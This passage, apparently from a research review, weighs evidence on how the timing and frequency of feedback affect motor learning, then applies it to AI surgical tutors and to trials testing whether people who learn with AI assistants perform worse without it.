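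Feedback frequency could still affect learning. The studies are underpowered, so their average is compatible with a small benefit from less feedback, no effect, or a small harm. An average can also hide effects that cancel. If constant feedback reduced learning of easy movements by 0.4 and improved learning of difficult ones by the same amount, the average in a meta-analysis with equal numbers of each would be zero, even though the feedback affected learning in every task.

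### Tasks on which more feedback helped

Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998) suspected something like this in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*. They first watched eight people practise for six days on a ski simulator, a machine on which people make slalom-like movements from side to side, and found that better performers pushed later in each swing. Then 27 other people practised for two days. Some saw live feedback about the timing of their push on every attempt, some on half their attempts, and some never. On the third day, when nobody got feedback, the people who had always had it pushed later than those who had never had it, and those who had had it half the time fell in between.

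So constant concurrent feedback left people with more of this skill than no feedback did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it generally prevents learning. Comparing constant feedback with half feedback tests the effect of frequency, but the only evidence there is that the averages fell in the expected order, which is somewhat weaker than the title suggests.

*More Feedback Is Better than Less* directly compared constant feedback with half feedback. Twenty blindfolded people practised reaching for a target with an unfamiliar combination of elbow and shoulder movements, something like a hook punch. A tone grew louder as their joints strayed from the pattern. Ten people heard it on all 100 practice reaches and the other ten on every second one. The groups were about equally accurate in practice, but the group with constant feedback was more accurate when tested without the tone,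 both immediately and the next day.

The researchers had predicted the opposite. With only ten people per group, a difference has to be around 0.9 standard deviations to be significant, so this study against the guidance hypothesis is as suspect as the small studies that support it.

The tone may also have helped because the people in the reaching experiment seem to have learned what the pattern was largely from the tone, so those who heard it half as often had half as many chances to learn it. By contrast, someone who has to move a slide in 550 milliseconds knows the goal from the start, and he learns from the feedback only how close he came.

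Rowing experiments have produced evidence for both concurrent and terminal feedback. Akizuki and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Sigrist and colleagues in which concurrent visual feedback helped people learn on a realistic rowing simulator. They also cite an earlier experiment, on a three-dimensional rowing movement, among those that favour terminal feedback. Its participants who got concurrent feedback through a display or through forces on the oar performed much better with it than without it. The feedback also led them to correct errors that did not matter for the task. But the participants who got terminal feedback could choose when to see it, so the experiment did not separate the effect of timing from the effect of choice.

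### Does difficulty explain the pattern?

Researchers usually reconcile these results with the challenge-point account, which Guadagnoli and Lee set out in 2004. On this account, people learn from an attempt only when it gives them new information, and they can use only so much information at once. How much they learn therefore depends on how difficult the task is relative to their skill, because a task that is too easy gives them little new information and one that is too hard gives them more than they can use.

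Feedback makes a task easier. A beginner on a ski simulator has to manage balance, rhythm and force together and may not know which of them went wrong, so constant feedback makes the task manageable. Someone who has moved a lever fifty times only has to work out whether that attempt was too fast or too slow, and with constant feedback he doesn't have to do even that. The best amount of feedback should therefore fall as a person gets better at a task.

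Several findings fit. Marschall and colleagues found the reversal in simple laboratory tasks and after a lot of practice. They note that in most of the studies people stopped improving after the first or second block of attempts, so they kept getting feedback when they had little left to learn from it. In the squeezing experiments, people who could choose when to get feedback chose concurrent feedback for about 60% of their first four squeezes and under 30% of their last four, without anyone telling them which was better. The older adults who benefited from concurrent feedback on a grip-force task may have found the task harder than students do.

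But a theory should predict how new experiments will turn out, and this one has a mixed record. Wulf and colleagues predicted before their second ski experiment that constant feedback would be better than feedback half the time on a complex task, and the averages came out in that order. The arm-coordination researchers used complexity as an explanation only after their own prediction had failed, and part of their evidence that the task was complex was that some participants had called it very demanding. Complexity alone does not explain the rowing results, since both movements were complex and the results differed.

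Researchers have no agreed way to measure how difficult a task is for a given person before they see how that person responds to feedback. If constant feedback helps, they can say the task was hard, and if it harms, they can say the task was easy or the learners had become good at it. They could even explain the odd result on the balance platform, where two-thirds feedback seemed to work and one-third did not, by saying that two-thirds happened to be the right level of challenge.

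Marschall and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They suggest that added feedback makes little difference in sport because athletes can usually see the result for themselves. A golfer watches the ball stop short of the hole whether or not a coach says anything. On that view, golf differs from a lever task in the information the learner already has, and added feedback would make little difference even if golf were quite easy.

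A fair test would take one task, make it easier for some people and harder for others, and give half of each group constant feedback. The challenge-point account predicts that constant feedback will lower later test scores for people given the easier version and raise them for people given the harder one. The experiment would need hundreds of participants, because it has to detect a difference between two effects that may each be small. Until somebody runs it, the account is a reasonable guide to where harm is likely. Some of its predictions have succeeded, but it leaves a lot of room to explain away failures.

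### How much confidence the evidence deserves

The case on timing is moderately strong for simple movements that people can steer by watching a display. Several experiments have found that concurrent feedback improves practice on such tasks but leaves people performing worse once it is removed, and the difference in the squeezing experiment was large. Experiments that gave students their result the instant they finished a movement tend to show the same pattern. However, the samples are small, nobody has pooled these studies with a correction for missing results, and some of the harm may come from testing people under conditions they had not practised. The case is weak for complex skills. In the medical trials, retention tended to be better with concurrent feedback, and the rowing results conflict.

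The evidence that less frequent feedback improves learning is weak even for simple movements. On tests a day or more later, the best estimate is a benefit of about 0.2 from giving less feedback, and that is probably too high because the studies most likely to lower it lack usable numbers. Constant feedback is unlikely to cause a large harm on average, but it could cause a small one, or a larger one only in easy and heavily practised tasks. Schorer, Cañal-Bruland and Cobley (2010) ran one of the few experiments on perception instead of movement, *Frequency of knowledge of results does not influence perceptual learning and retention*, and found that frequency made no difference to what novices learned or retained. Marschall and colleagues conclude from their own results that a teacher need not comment on every attempt, because learners who get feedback less often do not seem to learn less.

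## Does the finding carry over to work with an AI?

The timers, screens and tones in the movement experiments measured something simple and were always right. AI assistance usually differs because an AI system has to judge the work it comments on, and because most people use it for mental tasks. Only the first difference applies to surgical training with AI feedback, since the skill is still physical.

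### An AI tutor in simulated brain surgery

A laboratory at McGill University in Montreal has built an AI tutor for a surgical simulator on which students remove a virtual brain tumour. The student holds an ultrasonic aspirator, which removes tissue, in one hand and forceps, which seal bleeding vessels, in the other. Five times a second, the tutor compares the student's handling of the instruments with its estimate of what an expert would do. If the two differ too much for a full second, a voice gives one of six fixed instructions, such as to press less hard with the aspirator. The feedback is concurrent, but students get it only when they make an error.

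Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, compared three ways of teaching 97 medical students. One group heard the AI tutor while operating and then watched short clips of their own errors. A neurosurgery resident coached the second group in person during and after each attempt. The third group got feedback only after each attempt, when they saw their scores compared with expert benchmarks. All the students practised a five-minute operation five times, with no coaching during the first attempt, and then performed a longer and more realistic operation.

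The AI system also scored the students, from −1 for a novice to 1 for an expert. On the fifth practice attempt, the AI-taught students scored 0.27 higher than those who got feedback only afterwards, and 0.33 higher than those with a resident. But the AI tutor was still on, so these differences measure performance with assistance. In the realistic operation at the end of the same 90-minute session, the tutor was off. The AI-taught students averaged −0.23, those with a resident −0.26, and those with feedback only afterwards −0.34. None of these differences was significant.

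The AI group's lead had therefore shrunk from 0.27 to 0.11 over one group and from 0.33 to 0.03 over the other. The guidance hypothesis predicts that a lead will shrink when the feedback stops, but here the task changed at the same time. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the harder operation drew on more skills and so spread the students' scores more widely, making any real difference harder to detect. The AI group also stayed ahead, whereas the order had reversed in the squeezing experiment.

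Using the AI's own score is a little unfair to the residents, who did not know what the system measured, while the AI tutor coached its students on those measures. Two experts therefore rated videos of the final operation without knowing how each student had been taught. On a seven-point scale, they gave the AI-taught students 4.30, those taught by a resident 4.11 and those given feedback only afterwards 3.47. Only the difference between the AI group and the group given feedback afterwards was significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that real-time feedback leaves students with less skill, at least a few minutes later. The two experts barely agreed about individual students, and the AI group had also seen clips of its errors, so the benefit may not have come from the real-time instructions.

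### When the tutor goes quiet

A later trial at McGill came closer to a retention test. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, by Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, reports usable data from 87 of the 88 students recruited. All the students got feedback during four practice attempts but not afterwards. One group heard the AI tutor, and a second heard a resident repeat the AI tutor's exact words. In the third, the system alerted a resident to each error, and the resident coached the student freely.

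After resting for five minutes, the students repeated the task without feedback, and their overall scores did not differ significantly between groups. They then did the realistic operation, also without feedback. The freely coached students averaged −0.14, compared with −0.35 for those with the AI tutor alone and −0.32 for those who heard its words from a resident. Both differences were significant, though the second was only barely so.

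A person who can see the AI's data may teach better than an AI system limited to six instructions. However, one resident did all the free coaching, so the advantage may have come from that resident's teaching. The trial also cannot show whether real-time feedback harms learning, because every group received it.

Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*, analysed how the same students had handled their instruments with feedback and after it stopped. The AI tutor told students, among other things, to keep the two instrument tips closer together. Students with the AI tutor began with the tips about 11.8 millimetres apart. The distance was 9.9 millimetres on their last attempt with the tutor and 9.8 on the next attempt, without it. The force they used with each instrument hardly changed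 either. They had not improved much, but they kept that gain. The freely coached students went from 11.8 millimetres to 6.6 with feedback and 7.1 without it, so they lost a little of a much larger gain.

Davidovic and colleagues also counted the instructions students received over the four attempts. Students with the AI tutor received 1,464, about 12 per student per attempt or one every 25 seconds, and the number did not fall significantly with practice. The freely coached students received 728, and their rate fell by almost half between the first and last of the four attempts.

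The system gave feedback only when it detected an error, so better students received less of it because they made fewer errors. Their results therefore do not show that less feedback produced more skill. Feedback of this kind also fades without anyone planning it, as long as the learner improves, whereas feedback from a screen that shows the result of every attempt does not.

### The tests came too soon

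When students learned to push a slide along a track in a set time, groups that performed alike after ten minutes often differed after two days. The McGill trials ended within 90 minutes, so they could easily have missed such a loss. The word "retention" can mislead in this literature. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) lists "learning and skill retention" among its outcomes, but the measure was the realistic operation, a new task, so it tested transfer.

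The reviews published in 2026 have the same gap. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced microsurgical training* (Jamel, Jameel and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies, none with more than 50 participants. Most lasted a single session and did not track retention, although some reported gains that held up over a short series of sessions. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence very low.

In *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026) pooled three trials with 281 people and found no significant difference in technical skill between those taught by an AI system and those taught by a person. They warn that this does not show the two are equally good. Each measure of skill came from only two trials, and on the AI-computed score the two had opposite results, with AI-taught students 0.76 ahead in the trial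 by Fazlollahi and colleagues and 0.12 behind in the one by Giglio and colleagues.

The review is even less informative about timing. Despite its title, it includes the trial by Fazlollahi and colleagues, whose AI system gave feedback only after each attempt. It also leaves out the 97-student trial of real-time instruction. In the trial by Giglio and colleagues, the "human instruction" in the comparison came from residents who repeated the AI tutor's words.

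*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) pooled an overlapping set of studies. With the trial by Fazlollahi and colleagues left out, the average difference in the AI-computed score between AI-taught and human-taught students was zero. That average comes from the two trials of the real-time tutor. In the final operation, the AI-taught students scored 0.03 higher than the human-taught group in one trial and 0.03 lower in the other.

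None of this rules out a later loss of skill, which researchers could test for fairly easily. Some of the medical-training trials that Sattelmayer and colleagues reviewed retested trainees up to six weeks later. A similar trial with an AI tutor would need to give one group instruction in real time and another group the same information after each attempt, then test both groups weeks later without the tutor.

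### What changes when the work is mental

The McGill tutor works much like a coach, in that the student acts first and the tutor responds if something goes wrong. A lot of AI assistance with mental work does not follow this order. Suppose a student has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and writes 3x = 25. An AI system could mark the line as wrong or explain that she should have subtracted the 5. It could also have shown her x = 5 before she wrote anything, and then there would have been no attempt to give feedback on.

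The table compares the timed movement tasks and the surgical tutor with two common uses of AI in mental work.

| | Timed movement | AI surgical tutor | AI comments on a person's draft | AI writes the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an attempt? | One movement | Several minutes of continuous work | A sentence, clause or piece of code | Unclear; perhaps the person's review of the draft |
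| Does the person act first? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can they sense their own error? | Partly, from the feel of the arm | Partly; bleeding is visible, but force is hard to judge | Only if they know the subject or can test the result | They must find the AI's error instead |
| Error signal or answer? | Error signal | Error signal with a general correction | Error signal, often with the answer attached | Answer |
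| How often is it right? | Always | Not always | Varies with the task | Varies with the task |

The same product can belong in either of the last two columns. The contract system's column depends on whether the underlines appear before or after the lawyer has formed her own view.

Mental tasks also differ in what people can learn without outside feedback. A programmer can run code and see it fail, while a lawyer may not learn for years, if ever, that a contract clause was faulty. If added feedback matters less when people can see results for themselves, as some researchers suspect from the studies of sport, then constant AI comments should affect the lawyer's learning more than the programmer's. This prediction comes from the movement research, and the surgical trials do not test it.

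The AI's accuracy also matters. Across 15 results that Jamel and colleagues collected, AI models for tasks such as recognising instruments or stages of an operation had a median accuracy of about 84%, or roughly one error in six. A learner who accepts all of such a model's output will pick up some of its mistakes, but knowing that it errs gives the learner a reason to judge each case. Which happens probably depends on whether the learner knows enough to notice a mistake.

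### Answers as a form of physical guidance

An AI system that supplies the answer is more like physical guidance than feedback. In physical guidance, a teacher or a device moves the learner's limb, or blocks it from going the wrong way. A tennis coach might hold a beginner's wrist and swing the racket with her. Guidance prevents errors, whereas feedback informs the learner of errors she has already made. The guided beginner makes a good stroke without choosing how to make it, and has no mistake of her own to learn from.

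Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, compared the two directly. People practised moving to a target with either physical guidance or knowledge of results. For each kind of help, one group had it frequently and another had it less and less often as practice went on. On the retention test, the group that had frequent physical guidance did worst. On the transfer test, the two groups that had frequent help were the least accurate.

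If the parallel holds, an AI system that always supplies the answer should leave people with less skill than one that comments on their own attempts. The same experiment suggests that answers need not be harmful if people get fewer of them as they improve, since people given frequent guidance did worst. People given constant feedback also did badly on the transfer test, so the experiment doesn't show that such feedback is harmless. This is a single experiment, in a field where small studies have often misled people.

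Reading an answer also differs from having your arm guided. When someone else moves a learner's arm, she does not use her muscles as she would alone, so she practises a different movement. A learner who reads an answer can still work out why it is right, compare it with what she would have written, or cover it up and try for herself. Answers also contain information about method that a guided movement may not. Beginners in subjects such as algebra often learn more from studying worked solutions than from struggling with the same problems, though the advantage tends to disappear as they improve.

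The parallel is therefore strongest for people who take the answer and move on, such as a student who copies x = 5 and goes to the next equation without practising the algebra. It is weaker for a student who reads a full solution and then solves a similar equation herself, because she is being taught the method.

### Immediate feedback in mental tasks

Studies of immediate and delayed feedback in mental tasks only partly agree with the movement experiments. *Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning* (Kulik and Kulik, 1988) reviewed 53 studies. Students usually learned more from immediate feedback when researchers used real classroom quizzes and course material. Delayed feedback usually did better in laboratory experiments in which people learned the answers to a particular set of test questions. Kulik and Kulik concluded that delaying feedback typically hinders learning.

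Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "immediate". A student who gets her mark straight after answering a quiz question has already committed to an answer, so a movement researcher would call this terminal feedback. The classroom results therefore do not contradict the finding that feedback during an action can do harm.

They fit less well with the slide experiments, in which students who saw their time as soon as they finished did worse two days later than students who waited eight seconds. But the eight-second wait gave students a chance to judge a movement they could still feel. Someone who waits a day for a quiz result may not think about her answer in the meantime, and may not read the correction when it comes.

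Computer tutors that respond to each step of a problem are closer to concurrent feedback. Studies of these tutors conflict, even within one subject, programming in LISP. In Schooler and Anderson's study, mentioned earlier, students whose feedback was delayed did better on a later test than those who received it immediately. Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of Feedback Control in Computer-Based Tutoring*, found no such advantage. Students whose tutor made them correct every mistake immediately finished the exercises fastest and did about as well on later tests as students who could postpone their corrections or ask for feedback when they wanted it.

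The experiment closest to the problem of checking is in *Fostering the Intelligent Novice* (Mathan and Koedinger, 2005), where students learned to write spreadsheet formulas with one of two versions of a tutoring program. One version intervened as soon as a student entered a wrong formula. The other let the student see the numbers the formula produced, and helped her find the error only if she didn't notice it. Students who used the second version learned more.

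That agrees with the idea that people need a chance to catch their own errors. But Mathan and Koedinger argue that the right timing for feedback depends on what a tutor is meant to teach, not that delay is good in itself. A tutor meant to teach flawless formulas will interrupt at the first wrong one, while one meant to teach students to notice and repair their mistakes has to let some happen. On this view the patient tutor's feedback was not late, because it came as soon as the student had failed to notice an error, and noticing was the skill being taught. The students were still checking their own formulas, however, and somebody else's may be harder to check.

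In *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors*, Koedinger and Aleven (2007) explain that help saves time and keeps students from getting stuck, but too much of it spares them the thinking they need to practise. They argue that existing theory is not precise enough to predict how much help is best for a given student and task. The challenge-point account of movement has the same weakness.

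The designers of these tutors had to decide when to withhold an answer. A general-purpose AI system normally gives the answer to anyone who asks, so the user decides whether to try the problem first.

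## Do people who learn with AI do worse without it?

Researchers have tested this by giving some people a general-purpose AI system for part of a session, taking it away, and comparing their unaided performance with that of people who never had it. People who had used AI did worse afterwards in several trials, about as well in others, and better in one of the best-supervised trials. In most of these trials, people could ask the AI for anything, including the answer, so the trials test something closer to physical guidance than to constant feedback on a person's own attempts.

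### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so people only had to type "answer?" to get the correct answer. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and solving more problems didn't earn anyone more money.

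The people who had lost the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, while those who had never had it solved 74%. Part of this gap probably came from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could meet that standard by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably still included weak solvers of the kind excluded from the comparison group.

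Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 667 people to fix this problem. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers used those results and an attention check to decide who stayed in the analysis. The comparison group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared at the same point as the AI, so both groups had the same interruption. This time the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems and the comparison group solved 77%. The effect size was 0.20, down from 0.45 in the first experiment but still statistically significant.

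The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The 201 participants answered five questions with or without the AI, then three more alone. The AI group got 76% of those three right and the comparison group 89%, an effect of 0.42.

### Programmers learning a library

The fraction experiments mainly tested a skill that people were refreshing, since most adults have studied fractions before. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested a skill that was new to every participant. Its 52 participants were programmers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, one of which had to count off the seconds while other functions ran. All had instructions and web search. Half also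 had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, an effect size of 0.74. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Shen and Tamkin describe the scores as 17% lower, by which they mean percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, so the AI group earned about a quarter fewer marks. (Dividing 4.15 by 27 gives 15 points, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

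The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance, and several of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 finished both programs, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether a person can find and explain a fault in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. This is the study's most relevant result for anyone who will have to check an AI's code, but also one of its least secure, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and the quiz had only 14 questions across three types. Their explanation is that people learn to debug by running into bugs. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the task, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Programmers who retyped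 the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so spending longer on the code does not seem to have helped.

The researchers told the programmers that a quiz would follow, but also told them to finish the task as fast as they could, and paid everyone the same fee. These conditions resemble a job with a deadline more than a course.

### Puzzles with a price on help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) varied the price of help as well as its availability. The study analysed 124 adults who solved puzzles in which five clues fix the order of six objects. Each solved puzzle earned a point, and each point earned a small bonus. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no help. The other two could press a button that revealed the position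 of one object, which cost one group a tenth of a point and the other nearly twice as much. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave the right position.

People asked for help 6.67 times on average when it was cheap and 3.33 times when it was expensive. Even this difference is weakly supported. Wu and colleagues call it significant, but they used a one-sided test and a lenient threshold. With the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

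In the final phase, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. The cheap-help group was slower, averaging 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-help group and 87 for the expensive-help group. Access to help did not in itself slow people down, since the expensive-help group was at least as fast as the no-help group. All three groups also solved puzzles faster or more accurately than they had at the start. From the first phase to the last, the no-help group gained 1.95 correct objects per minute and the cheap-help group gained 1.32, although that difference too could well be due to chance. At worst, then, cheap help made people improve less than they otherwise would have.

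### Students who learned more with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes, supervised by proctors, to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone had an introductory text and the web. About half could also use AI, with a ChatGPT account already open on their screens. All the students then took a five-question test without AI or other resources. About a week later, they came back for ten more questions and a second essay, again without resources. Nobody had told them to expect another test.

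Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.21 higher a week later. The later difference was about four percentage points, on a test where the other students averaged 50%. It falls just short of statistical significance, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Graders also rated the second essays of students with AI access 0.24 standard deviations higher, again just short of significance. About a third of the students with access never used the ChatGPT account, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

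Contractor and Reyes report that students who had been allowed AI were about ten percentage points more likely to admit breaking the rules of the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain on that test from 0.28 to 0.15. The second test, a week later, is more reliable because no one broke the rules, and it is also more relevant to lasting skill. Its result is compatible with any benefit from zero to about 0.44.

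Students who had been allowed to use AI estimated its effect fairly accurately. On average, they guessed that it had raised their scores on the later test by 3 percentage points, slightly less than the actual gain, although they rated their own knowledge no higher than the other students rated theirs. Students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by about 25 points, over six times the actual gain.

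Neither experiment tests why AI helped these students and hurt the programmers, but two differences seem likely to matter. First, the students had little reason to rush, because they could not leave early and earned lottery tickets for right answers. Those with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that outside a laboratory many students would use AI to finish sooner. Second, AI replaced different kinds of work. For the students, it did some of the essay writing, while the test covered facts and concepts they could learn by reading. For the programmers, it did the coding and prevented many errors that would have taught them some of what the quiz covered.

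Other trials with students have often found better work but little change in knowledge. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024), students with ChatGPT support wrote better essays, but there was no detectable difference in how much they learned or how well they transferred it. The title refers to letting the AI do the planning and monitoring that learners usually do themselves. The experiment had only 117 students, so it could have missed even a moderate effect in either direction. Contractor and Reyes describe two similar results. In Munich, programming students with ChatGPT did better on a Java exercise but no better on the supervised test after it. In Nottingham, students who used ChatGPT to learn Esperanto did about as well on an exam as those without it, although they had attempted fewer practice questions.

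Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other trials with students and found that students who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on unaided tests. This average does not settle the conflict. Some of the trials tested AI tutors that withheld answers, some tested lessons in which a teacher guided the use of AI, and one large trial found that unrestricted GPT-4 lowered high-school students' exam scores. The average also excludes trials with working professionals and online volunteers, so it leaves out the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin.

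### Asking for hints and asking for answers

Figures from several of these trials suggest that AI may harm people who ask it for answers but not those who ask for hints or explanations. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification. The first group went on to solve 65% of the last problems, while the second solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers' screens and sorted the AI users into six styles, with average quiz scores ranging from 24% to 86%. The programmers who did well had asked for explanations or worked on the code themselves.

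The idea may be right, but these comparisons are weak evidence for it because people chose whether to ask for hints or answers. Someone who likes fractions may ask for a hint and would have done well on the last problems anyway, while someone who is tired or lost may ask for the answer and would have done badly anyway. Randomisation makes the people with AI similar, on average, to the people without it, but it doesn't make those who asked for hints similar to those who asked for answers.

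In the fraction experiment, 37 people who had the AI said they never used it, and the chat records mostly confirm this. Their experience was nearly the same as the comparison group's, yet they solved 89% of the last problems, compared with about 77% in that group. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so they were presumably better at fractions than average, or more motivated. The people who asked the AI only for hints may have differed in this way too.

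Liu and colleagues note that all these groups did about equally well on the three easy fraction problems at the start, but they accept that the comparison does not establish cause. A test that short and easy can hardly separate strong solvers from average ones, and it doesn't measure patience.

Some of the studies also have very small groups. The 86% average comes from two programmers, and none of the six styles had more than seven people. In the Middlebury experiment, students who had the AI write for them handed in much better first essays than the comparison group but had no advantage a week later. These students were 9% of the AI users, or about six people.

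Wu and colleagues report that people who asked for help with the puzzles did worse in the final phase, and that people who spent more of their time thinking before they asked improved more. But these people chose when to ask, so it is fairer to compare groups by the price of help, which the researchers set at random. Accuracy was the same in every price group. A fair test of hints against answers also needs researchers to assign them at random, and a few trials have done this.

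### Less learning or less effort?

People who had lost the AI in the fraction and reading experiments also skipped more problems, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence. If they are right, some of the fall in scores is not a fall in skill. A rough way to see how much is to separate the problems that people attempted from those they skipped:

share solved = share attempted × share of attempts that were right

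In the first fraction experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the last problems and solved 57%, so they solved 71% of the problems they attempted (57 out of every 80). The table shows the same calculation for all three experiments by Liu and colleagues.

| Experiment | Group | Skipped | Solved | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment | Lost the AI | 20% | 57% | 71% |
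| | Never had it | 11% | 74% | 83% |
| Second fraction experiment | Lost the AI | 10% | 71% | 79% |
| | Never had it | 7% | 77% | 83% |
| Reading | Lost the AI | 8% | 76% | 83% |
| | Never had it | 1% | 89% | 90% |

When only the problems that people attempted are counted, the three gaps shrink from 17 percentage points to 12, from 6 to 4, and from 13 to 7. By this estimate, skipped problems account for between 30% and 45% of the gap in scores, and wrong answers for the rest.

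The estimate assumes that people would have solved the skipped problems as often as the ones they attempted. They probably would have solved fewer, because people tend to skip what they find hard, so skipping probably explains less than estimated. Liu and colleagues treat skipping only as a sign of low motivation, since wrong answers weren't penalized, but people also skip problems when they can't see how to start. However, if some people attempted problems half-heartedly and got them wrong, low effort explains more than can be seen from skipping alone.

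Even the wrong answers don't necessarily mean that anyone lost a skill, since fifteen minutes with an AI system is unlikely to have damaged anyone's existing grasp of fractions. The comparison group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems on their own, and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People who asked the AI for answers missed most of that practice, which is never-skilling on a very small scale.

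The programmers' lower scores are harder to explain by a lack of effort on the quiz, because they had to learn most of what they knew about Trio in that session. Effort may still have mattered during the task. Some programmers who had the AI wrote afterwards that they had felt "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention to the library. The experiments that found harm cannot fully separate trying less during the task, which reduces learning, from trying less on the test, which only makes people appear to have learned less.

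How participants were paid may help explain why results differ. Liu and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin, paid people the same however well they did, and both found lower scores after AI use. Contractor and Reyes, and Wu and colleagues, rewarded right answers, and neither found lower accuracy. The four sets of experiments differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but it would be cheap to repeat the fraction experiment with a bonus for right answers on the last three problems. If the gap closed, a difference in effort probably caused most of it.

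A later test would also help, because irritation at losing a tool should fade within hours, while someone who never learned how Trio handles errors still won't know it a week later. But Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Wu and colleagues all gave their final tests in the same session in which people used the AI. Contractor and Reyes waited a week. Of the 14 trials they averaged, they list a one-week retention test for only one, in which 69 children and teenagers learned Python. Those who had used an AI code generator did about as well as the others on an immediate test. A week later they did somewhat better at modifying code, though the difference was only marginally significant.

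*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Aysa Fan, 2026) summarises the trial with the longest delay, by Barcaui. Among 120 students given a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Of three trials that tested people at least a week later, two have results that lean in favour of AI and one has results clearly against it. Same-day tests may make a passing reluctance look like a lack of skill, but they may also miss a real loss, as they did in some of the movement experiments.

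### What records of AI use leave out

Experiments that last an hour cannot show what years of AI use do to a person's skill. AI companies have records of millions of conversations that stretch over much longer periods, but Aysa Fan argues that these cannot answer the question either. The records show what people asked for and what they got. They do not show whether those people could now do the task alone. Fan writes K₀ for someone's unaided ability before a period of AI use and K₁ for their ability after it, so what they learned is

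ΔK = K₁ − K₀

The records contain neither number. They contain only the output, which Fan calls Y, such as the lawyer's corrected contracts.

Much of the recorded use is also in skilled occupations, where more people are applying expertise they already have (the "stock") than acquiring it ("formation"). The experiments measure unaided ability, mostly in learners, but the ones Fan reviews have at most about a thousand participants each. Fan calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap. The argument is about what nobody has measured, and Fan says explicitly that it does not show that AI is eroding skill across the population.

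Fan distinguishes the help a system offers from the share of the thinking a person then does. A student can read a hint without thinking about it, or take a full answer and check every line. Researchers can randomly assign the kind of help, but they cannot directly assign how hard somebody thinks.

Comparing aided coursework with unaided exams does not solve the problem, because the two also differ in format, stakes and timing. Fan found that 181 university students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they could not. But that gap could have existed without AI.

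Unsupervised tests are even less useful. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared problems that AI can easily answer with problems that it can't, on a large online platform for learning mathematics. After ChatGPT came out, students' retention of the problems AI can easily answer fell relative to the others on supervised tests. It rose on unsupervised tests, where the odds of a correct answer went up by 85% in total. The most likely reason is that students were using AI during the unsupervised tests. A school with only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were learning more.

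Experimenters also have trouble keeping people from using AI. In the first pilot for the programming study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record people's screens. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help, and anyone in either group who ignored the request would have made the comparison less reliable.

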